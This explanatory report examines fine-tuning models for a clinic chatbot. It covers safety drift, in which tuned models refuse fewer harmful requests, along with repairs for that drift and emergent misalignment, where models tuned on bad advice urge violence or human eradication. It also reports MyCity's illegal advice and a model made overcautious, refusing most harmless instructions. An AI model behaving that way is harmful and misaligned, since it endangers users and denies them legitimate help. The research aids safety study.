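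The damage depended on how much the new names resembled names the model already knew. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Attaching new facts to random codes did almost no harm, even with a million of them. Local clinics have names similar to those of other clinics, so teaching a model about them would probably cause similar mistakes. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) adds that fabrication is worst when a whole category of facts is new to the model, as a local directory would be.

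Kaplan and colleagues also tested a remedy, self-distillation, which adds a second term to the loss:

L = L(task) + λ L(distill)

The first term is the usual fine-tuning loss. The second measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of a frozen earlier copy, and λ sets the weight of this second term. With it, accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without it. Adapters protected the old facts much less. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that the simpler remedy of mixing old facts into the training set helped only partly. These experiments used short questions with one right answer, so we don't yet know how far self-distillation would help with advice to patients.

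### Rules that change, and New York's business chatbot

Fine-tuning can beat retrieval on new information when someone prepares enough questions. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, asked three 7-billion-weight models about events of 2024, which were too recent for their pre-training. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 per cent:

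| Method | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 28–33 |
| Continued pre-training on the articles | 32–39 |
| Retrieval from the articles | 65–75 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 81–88 |

The top result overstates the benefit of fine-tuning. Different language models wrote the training and test questions, but both worked from the same passages. The fine-tuned models also had a special output layer that could only pick one of the four options, which would not help a patient.

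For a rule that changes, the work of updating the system matters more than its test score. Each time the health service revises its referral protocol, a tuned model must be retrained on new examples and retested, whereas a retrieval system needs only the new document and retesting.

Poland's government combines fine-tuning with retrieval. The PLLuM team fine-tuned its models on 5,000 examples of answering from fetched passages, most of them built from government web pages. In 6 per cent of the examples, the question was unrelated to the documents, and the model had to learn not to answer. Rzeczpospolita's *Prawny asystent AI dla polskich urzędników* describes a PLLuM assistant for civil servants, still in testing, that a deputy minister said could cite a regulation that had come into force the day before. Fine-tuning could not be repeated often enough to keep a model that current.

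A chatbot that draws on official documents can still give wrong answers. In October 2023, New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot for business owners that ran on Microsoft's AI service and was billed as a source of trusted information from more than 2,000 city web pages. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reported that it told users that businesses could take a share of workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The law forbids all of this, with rare exceptions for vouchers. The city added a warning against using the answers as professional advice, but the chatbot answered yes when a reporter asked whether it could be used for professional business advice.

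Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the answers were "wrong in some areas" (Fortune, 2024) but kept the chatbot online. The city improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, 22 months after the first reports of illegal advice.

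At least two faults could produce such answers. The system may fetch the wrong page, which the model will then quote accurately, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) points out. The model may also answer from its general training even when the system fetches the right page. The journalists found the errors by asking ordinary questions, so asking the chatbot before launch about a short list of things the law forbids would probably have caught them too. The clinic could do the same with its own protocol.

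### Rare cases and when to refer

Clinic conversations include few emergencies, partly because people with crushing chest pain tend to go straight to hospital. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 conversations describe a heart attack. If they are of average length, they make up a thousandth of the training loss, so the contractor could see a very low loss even if the model mishandles all 20.

The time of day also matters, because the nurses wrote their replies during clinic hours. When a nurse told a patient at nine in the morning to come in once the doctor was free, the patient waited perhaps two hours. That advice may have been reasonable in every conversation in the training data, but a model that has learned from it to send people to the next available appointment will tell someone who writes at eleven at night to wait until morning.

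Examples can teach a model when to refuse if people write them for that purpose. The PLLuM team's preference training used over 40,000 human-labelled examples, with a strong emphasis on safety. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer fell from 70.7 to 0.8 per cent, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 0.4 to 5.2 per cent. Gupta and Tanwisuth, in their work on system prompts, used d′ to measure how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. If every safe answer to a harmful request counts as a refusal, d′ rises from about 2.1 to 4.0 here. The examples therefore seem to have improved the model's ability to tell the two apart as well as making it more cautious. System prompts mostly failed to improve that ability.

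Sending a patient with chest pain to hospital is different from refusing to answer a harmful request. The health service would need its own examples, such as descriptions of heart attacks paired with similarly worded descriptions of heartburn, and clinicians would have to write many of them because the records contain so few. It would also need to test directly whether the model refers patients when it should. The doctors in Ajibade and colleagues' study rated accuracy, safety, local fit, clarity and trustworthiness, but gave no separate score for sending a patient to care in time.

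### Who chooses the examples

The PLLuM team chose to train its model on e-mails that follow an official style rule many Poles ignore. Pęzik and colleagues acknowledge that real Polish e-mails start the second line both with and without a capital letter. Capitalisation matters little, but the clinic's contractor faces the same choice between what nurses actually wrote and what the protocol told them to write, and that choice can determine whether a patient goes to hospital.

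Much "local" data is also only partly local. Trained annotators wrote or adapted about half of PLLuM's fine-tuning examples, and most of the rest came from existing language datasets. HelpMum prompted GPT-4o to write questions and answers "from a Nigerian perspective", so much of that perspective came from an American company's model. GPT-4o and another American model, Claude, then wrote the test questions. HelpMum's staff chose the websites and the prompts, but no Nigerian mother helped judge the answers.

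Software can help to pick examples, though it needs people to state the aim. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, start from a large pool of possible examples and two small sets. A target set contains what the model should learn, and a reference set contains prompts on which its answers should stay the same. The method looks for the change in weights Δ that

maximises −gᵀΔ, subject to ½ ΔᵀFΔ ≤ ρ

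Here g is the gradient of the loss on the target set, so the first expression estimates how much the model improves on that set. F measures how much each change in the weights affects the model's answers to the reference prompts, and ρ caps the total effect. The software then selects the examples that come closest to producing this change in the weights. Jung and colleagues report less unwanted change in four settings, including medical questions. But the cap covers only what the reference set represents. If nobody includes emergencies in that set, the software may select examples that make the model's answers about emergencies worse.

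Developers have mostly asked the public for its views after settling the main choices. Respondents to the Apertus team's Swiss survey supported its charter almost unanimously, which suggests that the articles were too general to bring out disagreement. People who all want a chatbot to respect medical expertise may still disagree about whether it should tell someone with mild chest pain to make a two-hour journey at night.

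The PLLuM team got more specific results by letting people use the models. Native speakers wrote their own requests, compared two models' answers and gave reasons for their choice. They spotted e-mail openings that were grammatical but plainly translated from English, and the team used their judgements to help decide which versions to release. This gave the participants some say over the result, although the developers had already chosen the training data.

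### Consent and personal data

HelpMum included past chatbot conversations in its training data. Its terms of service allow it to use anonymised conversations for research and to improve the service, so each user accepted a general clause at most. No one asked the women of a district whether they wanted a model trained on their questions, which answers it should learn or who should own it. HelpMum owns the tuned models. The model also affects people who never wrote a message. A community can consent only if a body that can speak for it, such as a patients' council, is able to refuse. Users' conversations have also shaped PLLuM. Telepolis' *Duża premiera polskiego AI. Wypuszczono 11 modeli PLLuM* credits the safer answers of the newest versions to an analysis of real conversations in the project's public chat service.

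Attempts to anonymise training data can remove too little or too much. Ajibade and colleagues deleted the columns that held users' names, phone numbers, locations and account numbers, and they state that this made re-identification impossible. But deleting columns does not remove details that a patient typed in the message itself, which may include her village, her age and her husband's job. Software that searches the text can delete useful information. Rzeczpospolita reports that the Polish assistant's anonymising tool removed every date in a document, including the date of issue. In a clinic conversation, removing every date could delete medical information such as the day the pain began.

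The model trains on any identifying details left in the data. If a nurse's reply includes a patient's phone number, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce that number. Kocoń and colleagues cite research showing that models memorise more when they are larger and when passages are repeated in the data. Both HelpMum and the PLLuM team went through their examples three times. Deleting a patient's conversation from the training file after training does not change the model's weights. The dependable remedy is to fine-tune the original model again without that conversation. An adapter makes this affordable, but the health service would then have to repeat its tests.

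The clinic conversations also contain mistakes. The training loss doesn't measure whether advice was right, so training rewards the model equally for reproducing a nurse's errors and good advice. At two minutes each, one clinician would need about 667 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks, to review all 20,000 conversations, and would catch only replies that look wrong in the text. If a nurse reasonably told a patient to rest and the patient had a heart attack that night, someone would have to match the conversation with hospital records to find out. That is possible only while the conversation still identifies the patient, so the health service would have to do this checking itself before removing the names and giving the contractor any data.

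## Does tuning for a local task make a model less safe, and can the loss be repaired?

The tuned chatbot may be less safe than the model the contractor downloaded, even if clinicians have read all 20,000 conversations and found nothing harmful in them. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday requests and replies. Neither collection is meant to teach anything dangerous, but both models gave more harmful answers on average afterwards. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that another group saw the same effect in a Llama 2 model after training it on school arithmetic.

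Researchers call this kind of unintended change safety drift. The models of 2023 are now obsolete, so the early results are a poor guide to how much drift a contractor should expect today. Newer studies cover more recent open-weight models, including several tuned for medicine, and compare ways to reverse the damage.

### How much drift to expect

Fraser and her colleagues work for Canada's National Research Council and did their study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They tuned two small models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, on 14,624 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, leaving out any safety-related questions. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a computer's random choices. They saved a version of the model after each of five passes through the data. They gave every version 440 requests that a safe model should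 refuse, and used another language model to judge whether each version had complied.

The tuned versions complied more often than the originals for every combination of model and data, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. After four passes through Dolly, the smaller model could comply with 73 or 82 per cent of the requests, depending on the random seed. The same tuned version could also refuse a request one time and comply the next. A contractor who trains and tests a chatbot only once could therefore mistake chance variation for an improvement.

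The absolute scores are harder to interpret because Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to download pages named after the base versions, which normally have much less safety behaviour to lose.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, tested four chat models on a wider range of subjects. They built SafeTune, a software library that measures drift and applies published repairs. They trained a LoRA adapter with one pass through each harmless dataset and averaged the share of harmful requests refused over seven tests. The last five columns of this table give the change in percentage points after tuning on each subject:

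| Model | Refused before tuning (%) | Maths | Code | General requests (Dolly) | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1 | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5 | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell by at least 15.7 points in 11 of the 16 cases. In the other five, the change was under 6 points. Seth and colleagues ran each case only once, so changes that small might be due to the choice of seed. All of these models had adapters, so an adapter does not protect safety behaviour by itself.

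The subject of the training data only weakly predicts how much safety a model loses. Tuning on code lowered one model's safety score by 64.5 points and another's by 0.3. The measured loss also depends on the test. After medical tuning, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5 per cent of the harmful requests in one well-known test and 22.1 per cent in another, so a health service that used only the first would have thought the model fairly safe.

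Hosted models don't always become less safe when tuned. When Fraser and colleagues tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the tuned versions complied with fewer unsafe requests than the original. According to its log, the service checked each tuned model against OpenAI's usage policies before releasing it, and OpenAI may have added other protections that customers can't see. These safeguards did not stop one tuned version from writing a threat to kill that the researchers never got from the original. Still, a contractor who tunes a downloaded model gets no such check unless someone arranges it.

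### Tests of medical models

Two versions of II-Medical allow a fairly direct comparison, because their developer tuned them from Qwen3 models of the same size. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JMedEthicBench*, put 2,345 conversations in Japanese to these and other models. Each conversation had three turns and pressed the model to break the Japan Medical Association's ethical guidelines. Two language models scored the replies from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), with these averages:

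| Size | Qwen3 | II-Medical | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 5.60 | 4.50 | −1.10 |
| 32 billion weights | 6.40 | 4.85 | −1.55 |

The larger medical model scored below the smaller general one, so choosing a bigger model would not have made up for the tuning. The Japanese language did not cause the low scores either, since all six medical models in *JMedEthicBench* passed fewer conversations in English than in Japanese. However, the results apply best to users who are determined to make a chatbot misbehave, and most people who write to a clinic at night are not.

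Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, tested cases closer to the message about chest pain. They compared Qwen3-8B with a version tuned on medical dialogues and exam questions. Each model received the same cases twice, first in clean clinical language and then in the way patients talk. In one case, the patient worries at length about hair loss, complains of a scraped knee and mentions in passing a sudden stabbing pain in the chest. The model had to pick the most urgent problem.

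With clean wording, the original model picked correctly in 38 of 40 such cases and the tuned version in 34. When the wording changed, the original reversed 8 of its correct answers and the tuned version 10. In another 40 cases, the patient's account contradicted the clinical findings, such as when a patient denied drinking but blood tests pointed to alcohol. The original reversed 9 of 33 correct judgements in these cases, and the tuned version reversed 14 of 28. Changing only the patient's sex, age or place of residence noticeably altered the facts the model picked out in 6 of 40 cases before tuning and 13 of 40 after.

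Shen and colleagues conclude that tuning made the model worse on every safety measure, but the tuned version extracted slightly more from emotional messages, where both versions did very badly. The samples are also small, and by a simple comparison of proportions, none of the three differences in reversals and fairness is statistically significant at the usual threshold. The low p-values in the paper come from comparing the tuned model with its own answers to the clean cases, or with a different model. Still, the tuned model did worse in all three comparisons, and a clinic could cheaply run a larger version of the test with messages in its own patients' words.

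### Why two studies disagree about UltraMedical

The most dramatic result for a medical model comes from Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*. They wrote 1,100 questions whose answers could help someone do serious physical harm, for example by poisoning another person. Many of the questions sound like ordinary clinical or forensic enquiries. A language model judged which answers were unsafe, and agreed with human reviewers on 91 per cent of a sample. The results for five relatives of Llama 3.1 8B show how much depends on the starting point:

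| Version | Starting point | Unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's base model | none | 59.7 |
| Meta's chat version | base model | 1.6 |
| UltraMedical | chat version | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | chat version | 4.8 |
| Aloe-Beta | base model | 23.9 |

Li and colleagues report that medical tuning made UltraMedical 59.6 points worse on safety and Aloe-Beta 35.8 points better. Both figures are correct, but each measures change from the model's own starting point, and those starting points were very different. UltraMedical was tuned from a chat model that almost never gave an unsafe answer, while Aloe-Beta was tuned from a base model that gave unsafe answers more than half the time. Aloe-Beta is still 22.3 points worse than Meta's chat version, so a health service choosing between the two would have no safety reason to prefer Aloe-Beta.

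Aloe-Beta's developers included safety-focused medical examples in its training data, and Li and colleagues credit these for the improvement. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training Aloe-Beta without those examples. UltraMedical ended up about as unsafe as a model with no safety training. A third medical model, tuned from the same chat version, lost only 3.2 points. So a modifier can tune a model on medicine without removing most of its refusals, but people can't tell from the word "medical" in a model's name whether it kept them.

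Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, found nearly the opposite for these two families. They gave 270 harmful instructions, including one to ignore an emergency alarm, to models that controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room. Tuning had no significant overall effect across 14 medical models and their general counterparts, but UltraMedical models broke the ethical rules less often than their counterparts, and Aloe models broke them more often.

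The choice of comparison model explains the conflicting findings on Aloe's safety. If Nakao and Takemoto used the ordinary chat versions for comparison, as seems likely, both studies find Aloe less safe than a general chat model. Aloe looks safer only when compared with the base model.

The test itself seems to explain UltraMedical's result. All 17 models of the Llama family broke the rules in more than 60 per cent of the robot cases, averaging 80.7 per cent. Meta's chat model refuses to explain how to poison someone, but Llama chat models apparently carry out most harmful instructions when they control a robot, so tuning has few refusals to remove. Nakao and Takemoto point out that the robot needs commands in a rigid format, and that safety training from ordinary conversation tends to carry over badly to such formats. Tuning might also have made UltraMedical worse at writing commands, including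 harmful ones, but the reported results don't show whether it did.

Li and colleagues' result is the more relevant of the two for a chatbot that only writes text. If the health service later lets its chatbot book appointments or alert staff through automatic commands, it would need to test that setup separately, even if the model's weights stay the same.

### Why harmless examples have this effect

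The most familiar explanation is forgetting, in which the new training disturbs weights that also produce refusals. Fraser and colleagues tested this by having the Llama model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself, then training it on its own answers with the same procedure. Compliance with unsafe requests rose far less than it had with the original answers, and after one pass through the Dolly questions it even fell. The act of training therefore causes little drift by itself, and something about unfamiliar answers causes the rest.

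That experiment is the most direct evidence on the cause, but it doesn't show what the "something" is. A model usually gives high probabilities to the words of its own answers, so training on them produces a small loss and a small gradient, and the weights barely move. Drift might therefore depend on how far the weights move, whatever the new text is about. If so, the learning rate and the number of passes would matter as much as the choice of examples.

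Another explanation starts from the finding, by several groups, that refusals depend on a small number of directions in the space of a model's weights and activations. Seth and colleagues summarise this work as showing that training for an ordinary task overwrites those directions, and that refusals decline as the damage grows. Other researchers dispute this explanation because they find that changes for safety and changes for ability do not separate cleanly. If so, no repair could restore safety without disturbing ability.

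The evidence conflicts on how the format of tuning data affects safety. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 study that attributed the worst damage to lists, bullet points and mathematical notation. In SafeTune's tests, tuning on mathematics lowered safety by at most 5.6 points, the smallest drop for any subject. The two studies used different models and data, and neither shows that removing bullet points from the clinic's data would make the tuned model safe.

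Nakao and Takemoto suggest that medical tuning rewards a model for following instructions, because the examples nearly always contain an answer. In the clinic's data, a nurse replies helpfully to almost everyone, so the contractor would be training the model on 20,000 examples of compliance and very few of refusal. This explanation fits the improvement in Aloe-Beta, whose data included safety examples, but it fits the mathematics results less well, since every school problem also gets an answer. Shen and colleagues propose instead that medical tuning teaches terminology and format to the detriment of reasoning, but they did not test this hypothesis.

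All these explanations concern training on harmless data. Narrow training on harmful advice can cause a broader change known as emergent misalignment, which probably has partly different causes.

### Safety examples and constraints during training

The contractor can try to prevent drift by mixing safety examples into the tuning data. The Polish PLLuM team added its safety examples later, during preference training. The clinic's examples should include dangerous requests with good refusals, and emergencies with replies that send the patient to hospital. A set that contained only refusals could teach the chatbot to decline questions about chest pain.

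Other methods constrain the training itself. One approach, gradient surgery, compares two gradients at each step. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the clinic conversations and s the gradient of the loss on a set of safety examples. If their product g·s is negative, a step that improves the clinic answers will make the safety answers worse. The method then removes the part of g that conflicts with s:

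g′ = g − (g·s / s·s) s

For example, a model with only two weights might have g = (1, −3) and s = (1, 1). Then g·s is −2 and s·s is 2, so g′ = (2, −2). Because g′·s is 0, a small step along g′ leaves the safety loss roughly unchanged, whereas a step along g would have raised it. The model still learns from the clinic conversations, though in a slightly different direction. The protection is approximate because real steps are not infinitely small, and it covers only behaviour that resembles the safety examples.

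A related option is to add a penalty whenever the model moves too far from a safe reference copy, similar to how self-distillation helps a model retain old facts. Both methods require the contractor to repeat the fine-tuning with the constraint in place, which takes hours and requires the original conversations. If the contractor has deleted them for privacy reasons, or delivered only the finished weights, the health service can't use these methods by itself.

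### Repairs to a finished model

Merging works on the finished weights and needs no conversations. The modifier takes the original model, gives a copy of it extra safety training, and subtracts the original weights from the new ones. The difference, τ, is an estimate of what safety training changes. The modifier then adds a multiple of it to the tuned model:

τ = θ(safety-trained) − θ(original)

θ(repaired) = θ(tuned) + ατ

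θ stands for all the weights of a model, and α sets the strength of the repair. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the original, 0.58 after extra safety training and 0.41 after the clinic tuning. Then τ is 0.08, and the repaired weight is 0.49 at α = 1 or 0.57 at α = 2. The calculation takes seconds. It can't tell whether the move from 0.50 to 0.41 damaged a refusal or taught the model a local phrase, and a larger α risks undoing useful learning along with the harm. The only way to choose α is to try several values and test both safety and medical ability at each.

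More selective versions change only some layers or even single units. SafeMerge, for example, works layer by layer. These methods alter less of the model, but they depend on finding the parts responsible for safety behaviour, and researchers disagree about where those parts are. A contractor can also keep a safety correction in a separate adapter, which makes it easy to remove if it causes trouble but no more effective.

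Unlearning starts from the finished model too, and trains it away from harmful answers. Its standard method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), resembles DPO with only the rejected answer left in:

L = −(2/β) log σ( −β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

The loss falls as the harmful answer y⁻ becomes less probable than it was at the start. As with DPO, the probability that y⁻ loses may go to answers that nobody checked, so modifiers add a set of ordinary examples to preserve the model's abilities. People also have to write down the harm in advance. This is easier for weapons than for clinical advice, because whether "wait until morning" is dangerous or sensible depends on the message it answers.

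Seth and colleagues applied one method of each kind to four tuned models. The figures are average shares of harmful requests refused, in per cent:

| Tuned model | Before tuning | After tuning | Merging | Gradient surgery | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
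| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

Merging recovered most of the loss in the three badly affected models but did not return any of them to its original level. The slower methods raised scores well above that level, but the gain may be smaller than it looks, because a model that refused every request would score 100. The refusal average doesn't show whether a model has better judgement or is only more cautious. Gupta and Tanwisuth's two measures address the same problem for system prompts. SafeTune separately measures refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming. A clinic would need that figure before choosing a repair, because a parent who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a child needs an answer.

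The repairs also differed in how they affected ability. After gradient surgery, the mathematics model scored 8.9 points higher on school mathematics than the unrepaired version, and the law model scored 10.1 points higher on legal questions. But another repair, SCRUB, reduced a model's mathematics score to zero. Several methods of constrained training barely improved on ordinary tuning, and refusals stayed at or below 22 per cent when Seth and colleagues tried them on other model families. These results come from single runs by the makers of the software, which are enough to show that published repairs can fail on a new model but not to rank the successful ones.

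### A clinical assistant and a lending assistant

SafeTune's medical case closely resembles the clinic's. Seth and colleagues tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors, and it became a helpful medical assistant. But its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent, so the share it did not refuse more than tripled. Its score on a test of medical knowledge stayed level, so a health service that tested only medical knowledge would not have noticed the drop in refusals.

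In this case the contractor could choose any of the repairs, since it would have the original model, the tuned model and the consultations. Merging would be the quickest to try. The health service should still ask for both the medical score and the refusal score after the repair, because the refusal score collapsed during tuning while the medical score stayed level.

The lending case shows in more detail how a repair can succeed on a general test and miss the problem that matters. Here Seth and colleagues tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions and measured four things at each stage:

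| Stage | Harmful requests refused (%) | Unfair-lending prompts refused (%) | Answers that used traits such as sex or religion (%) | Decision quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 91.5 | 8.3 | 66.7 | 0.341 |
| After tuning | 87.5 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 0.524 |
| After repair of the weights | 93.5 | 4.2 | 91.7 | 0.616 |
| After repair and steering | 97.5 | 8.3 | 83.3 | 0.622 |

On the general test, tuning did little harm and the repair more than reversed it. On the fair-lending test, the repaired and steered model still used traits such as sex or religion in 83.3 per cent of its answers, compared with 66.7 per cent before tuning. The original model also did poorly, so restoring its behaviour would not have produced a fair assistant.

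The percentages in the two middle columns are consistent with a test of 24 prompts. If the test was that size, the model refused two unfair prompts before tuning, none after it and two again at the end, which is very weak evidence of recovery.

The strength of the correction mattered here as well. Strong steering of the later layers, where SafeTune had mostly located the problem, made the assistant much less useful. A gentler intervention in earlier layers worked better. The best place to repair a model may therefore not be the part that software identifies as damaged.

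### Reminders and filters around the model

A deployer without access to the weights can still add protection outside them. Nakao and Takemoto put reminders to behave responsibly before and after each instruction to the 17 models that had broken the rules most often. The average violation rate fell from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent. But one small medical model, MedGemma 4B, went from refusing 7.0 per cent of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3 per cent. Deployers therefore need to test even a reminder on the exact model that will receive it.

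Filters can block more harmful messages, but they can also block more harmless ones. A filter is a separate, usually smaller model that reads each message and blocks those it classes as unsafe. In tests by Li and colleagues, Meta's Llama Guard filter blocked 98.6 per cent of the harmful medical questions. It also blocked either 6.4 or 7.4 per cent of harmless clinical ones (the paper gives both figures). A tool from OpenAI blocked almost no harmless questions but let through more than half of the harmful ones.

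A blocked message also gets no useful reply. Li and colleagues scored each system on how well it offered safe help, such as general advice and a referral to a doctor. Meta's chat model scored 96.2 out of 100 alone and 1.3 behind the filter, because the filter's fixed refusal replaced the model's own, more helpful one. The health service could reduce this problem by writing a better fixed reply that includes the emergency number. But the filter screens for dangerous requests, and a patient who describes chest pain is not making one, so it would pass the message to the chatbot and do nothing about the advice that came back.

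### Testing again after tuning and after repair

No repair in these studies guarantees that a model is safe. Unlearning may hide harmful behaviour without erasing it, and Seth and colleagues cite work in which light further training brought such behaviour back. A health service that retrains its chatbot on new conversations every few months could accidentally undo the repair. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove safeguards deliberately.

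For the clinic, a larger gap is that the tests mostly count refusals of harmful requests, and none counts how often a model sends patients with emergencies to hospital before and after tuning. Because refusals and referrals depend on the same weights, a large loss of refusals is a good reason to suspect a loss of referrals, though it doesn't prove one. A repair that restores refusals may not restore referrals, as the lending assistant's case suggests.

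The contractor should therefore test the original, tuned and repaired models on the same messages. Clinicians should write these messages, including emergencies described in the words patients use and harmless complaints that sound similar. The contractor should run the test at the temperature the health service will use, and repeat it because Fraser and colleagues found large differences between identical runs. If possible, it should also train the adapter with several seeds, since one good result may be luck.

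Comparing the models message by message gives a clearer answer than comparing two averages. Suppose the original refers 291 of 300 emergencies to hospital and the tuned model refers 279. The drop of 12 could come from 16 patients who lost a correct referral and 4 who gained one. If tuning had made no difference, the 20 changed answers should split about evenly, and a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur only about once in 85 tests. The contractor would have good evidence of drift, and a clinician could read the 16 transcripts before anyone decides whether to repair the model or go back to the original.

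## How can bad advice on one subject change a model's answers on others?

Tuning on harmless examples mainly makes a model refuse fewer dangerous requests. Tuning on harmful examples from one subject can also make it give harmful answers on subjects the examples never mentioned, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, after training on bad car-repair advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who wanted money quickly rob a bank.

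Weakened refusals matter only when a user asks for something dangerous, but emergent misalignment can harm someone who asked an innocent question. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by tuning a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI, their employer, had never trained to refuse. This version refused almost nothing before the tuning, yet training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version given the same training.

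### From insecure code to medical advice

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The tuned model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get cash and called for the eradication of humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Fine-tuning alone did not explain this, because the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

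Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Wang and colleagues report that in Turner's tests, a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of its answers were coherent. A rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix could produce the effect.

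Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. Training on any set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while training on the correct sets did not. The subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than the obvious ones, so a reviewer who looks only for obviously bad advice could miss the more harmful data.

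Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used Turner's data to tune a small Qwen model with 3 billion weights. They trained a separate adapter on bad advice in each of three subjects, then asked each tuned model 168 unrelated questions, eight times each. Another language model judged the 1,344 answers from each tuned model and rated 26.8 per cent misaligned after medical training, 34.5 per cent after financial training and 27.3 per cent after sports training. A version trained on good medical advice gave no misaligned answers in 112 attempts, but it was asked different questions, so the comparison is rough.

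### Why narrow training has broad effects

The best-known explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character from their pre-training text, and that bad examples strengthen the wrong ones. A simplified calculation shows why training would favour this. Suppose a model's answers are a mixture, 99 per cent from a careful adviser and 1 per cent from a reckless one. The careful adviser would give a certain piece of bad advice with probability 0.001, and the reckless one with probability 0.2:

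p(bad advice) = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 0.003

The answer in this example has a probability of 0.003, so its loss is −ln 0.003, or about 5.8. If training raises the reckless adviser's share to a half, the probability rises to about 0.1 and the loss falls to about 2.3. This one change makes all the bad answers in the training set more likely, but it also means that the reckless adviser answers half the questions about money.

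Wang and colleagues looked for such characters, or personas, inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activation had increased markedly after tuning and steered the model with each one. The feature with the strongest effect was normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the tuned versions suppressed the misalignment.

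Features of this kind also exist in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered single features in four open-weight models. This raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent in normal models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. They traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did. The model may need examples of answering users as a villain, not just text about villains.

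Another explanation is that examples of bad medical advice fit a pattern of bad advice about everything as well as they fit one limited to health. The loss doesn't penalise the broader pattern, because the data contain no other subjects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites work by Anna Soligo and colleagues showing that the broad change is easier for a model to learn. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's group could also confine the bad behaviour to its subject by adding a penalty for departing from the original model, much like the one in self-distillation. A model can therefore learn the narrow pattern, though ordinary training tends not to produce it.

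There is also evidence that different bad datasets change the same parts of a model. Soligo's group built a steering vector, a direction in a model's activations, from the model's misaligned and aligned answers. Removing that direction from several differently tuned models made them all behave better. Haseeb and Tahir later studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. In each of three models, they ranked 368 heads by how strongly each pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of even one head appearing in all three top fives would be about one in a thousand.

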